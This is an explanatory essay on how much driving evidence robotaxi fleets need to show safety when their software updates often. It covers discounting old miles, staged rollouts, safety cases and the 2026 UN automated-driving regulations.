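In 2024 about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet needs to drive $3/(1.2\times10^{-8})$, or 250 million miles without a death. Preliminary figures for 2025 are closer to 1.1, which raises the requirement to about 270 million. A fleet with one death can still meet the 2024 standard, but it needs about 395 million miles.

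A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 250 million miles in about 14 months, while ten test cars would need more than 450 years. But if the large fleet changes its software every six weeks, each version drives only about 25 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the upper limit on the version's death rate is still 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate. A version's own miles therefore could not show that it is safe before the next version replaced it.

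The national rate is also a poor comparison for robotaxis, because it includes motorcycles, old cars and fast rural roads. If similar cars in the same city have half the death rate, the fleet needs twice the miles. And the formula assumes that events are independent, but all the cars in a fleet may share a fault. For example, a year of driving in dry weather provides almost no evidence of how 4,000 cars with the same software will behave in a flood.

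Operators can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths. If human drivers have one crash of a certain kind per million miles, the large fleet needs to drive only 3 million miles without one, which takes five days. Near misses are more common still. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of near-miss indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator showed a higher risk for the crash in about 88 of 100 random comparisons with normal driving.

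These scores do not show that a fleet with fewer near misses will have fewer deaths. An update can also change what an indicator means. The filtered cars of Xu and colleagues pulled out in front of others at gaps most people would refuse, and never collided in simulation. An indicator based on human driving would have rated them dangerous. The same indicator could also miss a new fault that produces no near misses before it causes a crash.

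### How much of the old record still counts?

One way to give an updated fleet some credit for its past is to count old miles at a discount:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=w\,n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}},\qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

Suppose the old version drove 250 million miles without a death. If $w=0.9$, the new version needs another 25 million miles to reach the same level of evidence, which takes the fleet six weeks. If $w=0.5$, it needs 125 million, or about seven months. If $w=0$, it needs the full 250 million.

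The case for a high $w$ is that most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Engineers can run both versions on recorded trips and compare their decisions. Suppose the two differ in 1 per cent of miles, and those miles used to be about as dangerous as any others. Even if they became ten times as dangerous, the overall rate would rise by only 9 per cent. Setting $w$ to zero would also discourage companies from fixing known faults, because a company that fixed one would lose its whole record.

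But the miles that an update affects rarely carry average risk. If that 1 per cent carried half of all the risk, the same tenfold increase would make the fleet 5.5 times as dangerous overall. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update to its predictions and affected a situation that makes up a tiny share of driving.

Learned systems make the comparison harder, because retraining adjusts many weights at once and engineers can't point to the part that changed. This applies especially to end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions. A Japanese paper for the UN's drafting group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists concerns that outsiders have little insight into such systems' decisions and that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce or to trace to a cause after an accident.

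A fleet's past driving can become weaker evidence of safety even if its software stays the same. When a city's robotaxi fleet grows from 1,000 to 4,000 cars, it drives four times as many miles but has 16 times as many pairs of cars that could meet, so each car meets other robotaxis about four times as often per mile. The old record contains relatively few of these encounters, and even fewer with several robotaxis at one junction.

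A company could instead point to its record of updates. If 30 updates in a row caused no serious new fault, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the share of updates that do. This is weak evidence, and it assumes that the next update resembles the previous 30. The record is still relevant because it measures how often a change makes the fleet less safe.

No single value of $w$ seems defensible, because how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what the update changed. After an update to route planning, most of the evidence about the brakes can carry over. If the update changes how cars predict what a school bus will do, the earlier evidence about school buses should count for very little.

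### Releasing a change in stages

A company that can't wait 14 months can still limit the damage from a bad update. It usually starts by testing the new software in simulation and with replay, which runs the software on recorded traffic. Replay is fast and includes rare situations that real cars have met, but the recorded drivers can't react to the new software. If the new version brakes half a second earlier than the old one, the recorded car behind keeps to its old path and drives through it. Engineers can replace that car with a simulated driver, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulated driver is.

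After tests with a person at the wheel, the company can install the update in a small part of the fleet. Suppose the update has a fault that causes one dangerous event every 100,000 miles. If the company updates 40 of its 4,000 cars, the fault has only a 34 per cent chance of showing up within a week. If it expands the update to 400 cars the following week, the chance that week is over 98 per cent. The company should expect between four and five dangerous events over the two weeks, compared with 42 in a single week if it had updated every car at once.

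Small rollout stages can miss faults that occur only when updated vehicles meet each other. When 1 per cent of the cars have the update and are spread evenly across the city, only one in 10,000 encounters within the fleet involves two updated cars. A fault that makes two of them wait for each other forever at a narrow gap would probably stay hidden. The share rises to one encounter in 100 when 10 per cent of the cars have the update, and to one in four at 50 per cent. The company could find such faults sooner by putting all 40 updated cars in one district, where they would meet often.

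The company also needs a way to recover from a faulty update. Reinstalling the old version works unless the update was needed because a traffic rule changed or a new type of van joined the fleet.

### An argument that engineers can revise

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument for putting a vehicle on the market. The case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence.

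Suppose an operator adds vans with weaker brakes. One claim might be that every vehicle can always stop without hitting another. The argument is the filter's proof, which requires each vehicle to broadcast its true braking strength. The evidence is brake tests on the vans and radio tests with neighbouring vehicles. If the vans' brakes later wear, the engineers can see that the brake tests no longer support the claim and must be repeated, while the radio tests remain valid.

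A safety case suits a changing fleet better than one overall score, because it shows which evidence no longer applies. But the company usually writes the case itself, and the case can only cover hazards that somebody thought of. A case that covered each traffic rule separately could have missed the conflict behind Waymo's school-bus fault.

### What the United Nations rules require

Safety cases are central to two sets of rules that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text for countries under a different agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of that text into its own law, or to give notice that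 it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for this regulation. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

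Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life and can be audited. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations and other tests are credible, submit a safety case, and demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

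After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring how its vehicles perform, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The January draft required manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). In April the European Commission proposed clearer wording on how these reports should lead to analysis and system updates (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

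The treatment of updates is less settled. The drafting group still had "system updates and thresholds" on its lists of topics in spring 2026, and a second phase of work on the new rules is now under way. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them, and the forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to it in September 2026.

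In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development, testing and control of changes, so that authorities could avoid approving every model update again. This would suit policies that are retrained often, since no authority could examine a new version every week. But a company could follow its procedures and pass the audit even if its new version fails to stop for school buses.

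The United Kingdom has considered approving driving systems separately from vehicles, so that authorities need not repeat the whole assessment for each vehicle type. Its paper acknowledges that the requirements are hard to divide and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Stopping distance, for example, depends on both the software and the brakes. Another UK paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.

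Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicle types, but some failures involve groups of vehicles. Vehicles of two approved types could still block each other at a narrow junction, or thousands of approved cars could request remote help in the same minute. The UK has proposed considering requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.
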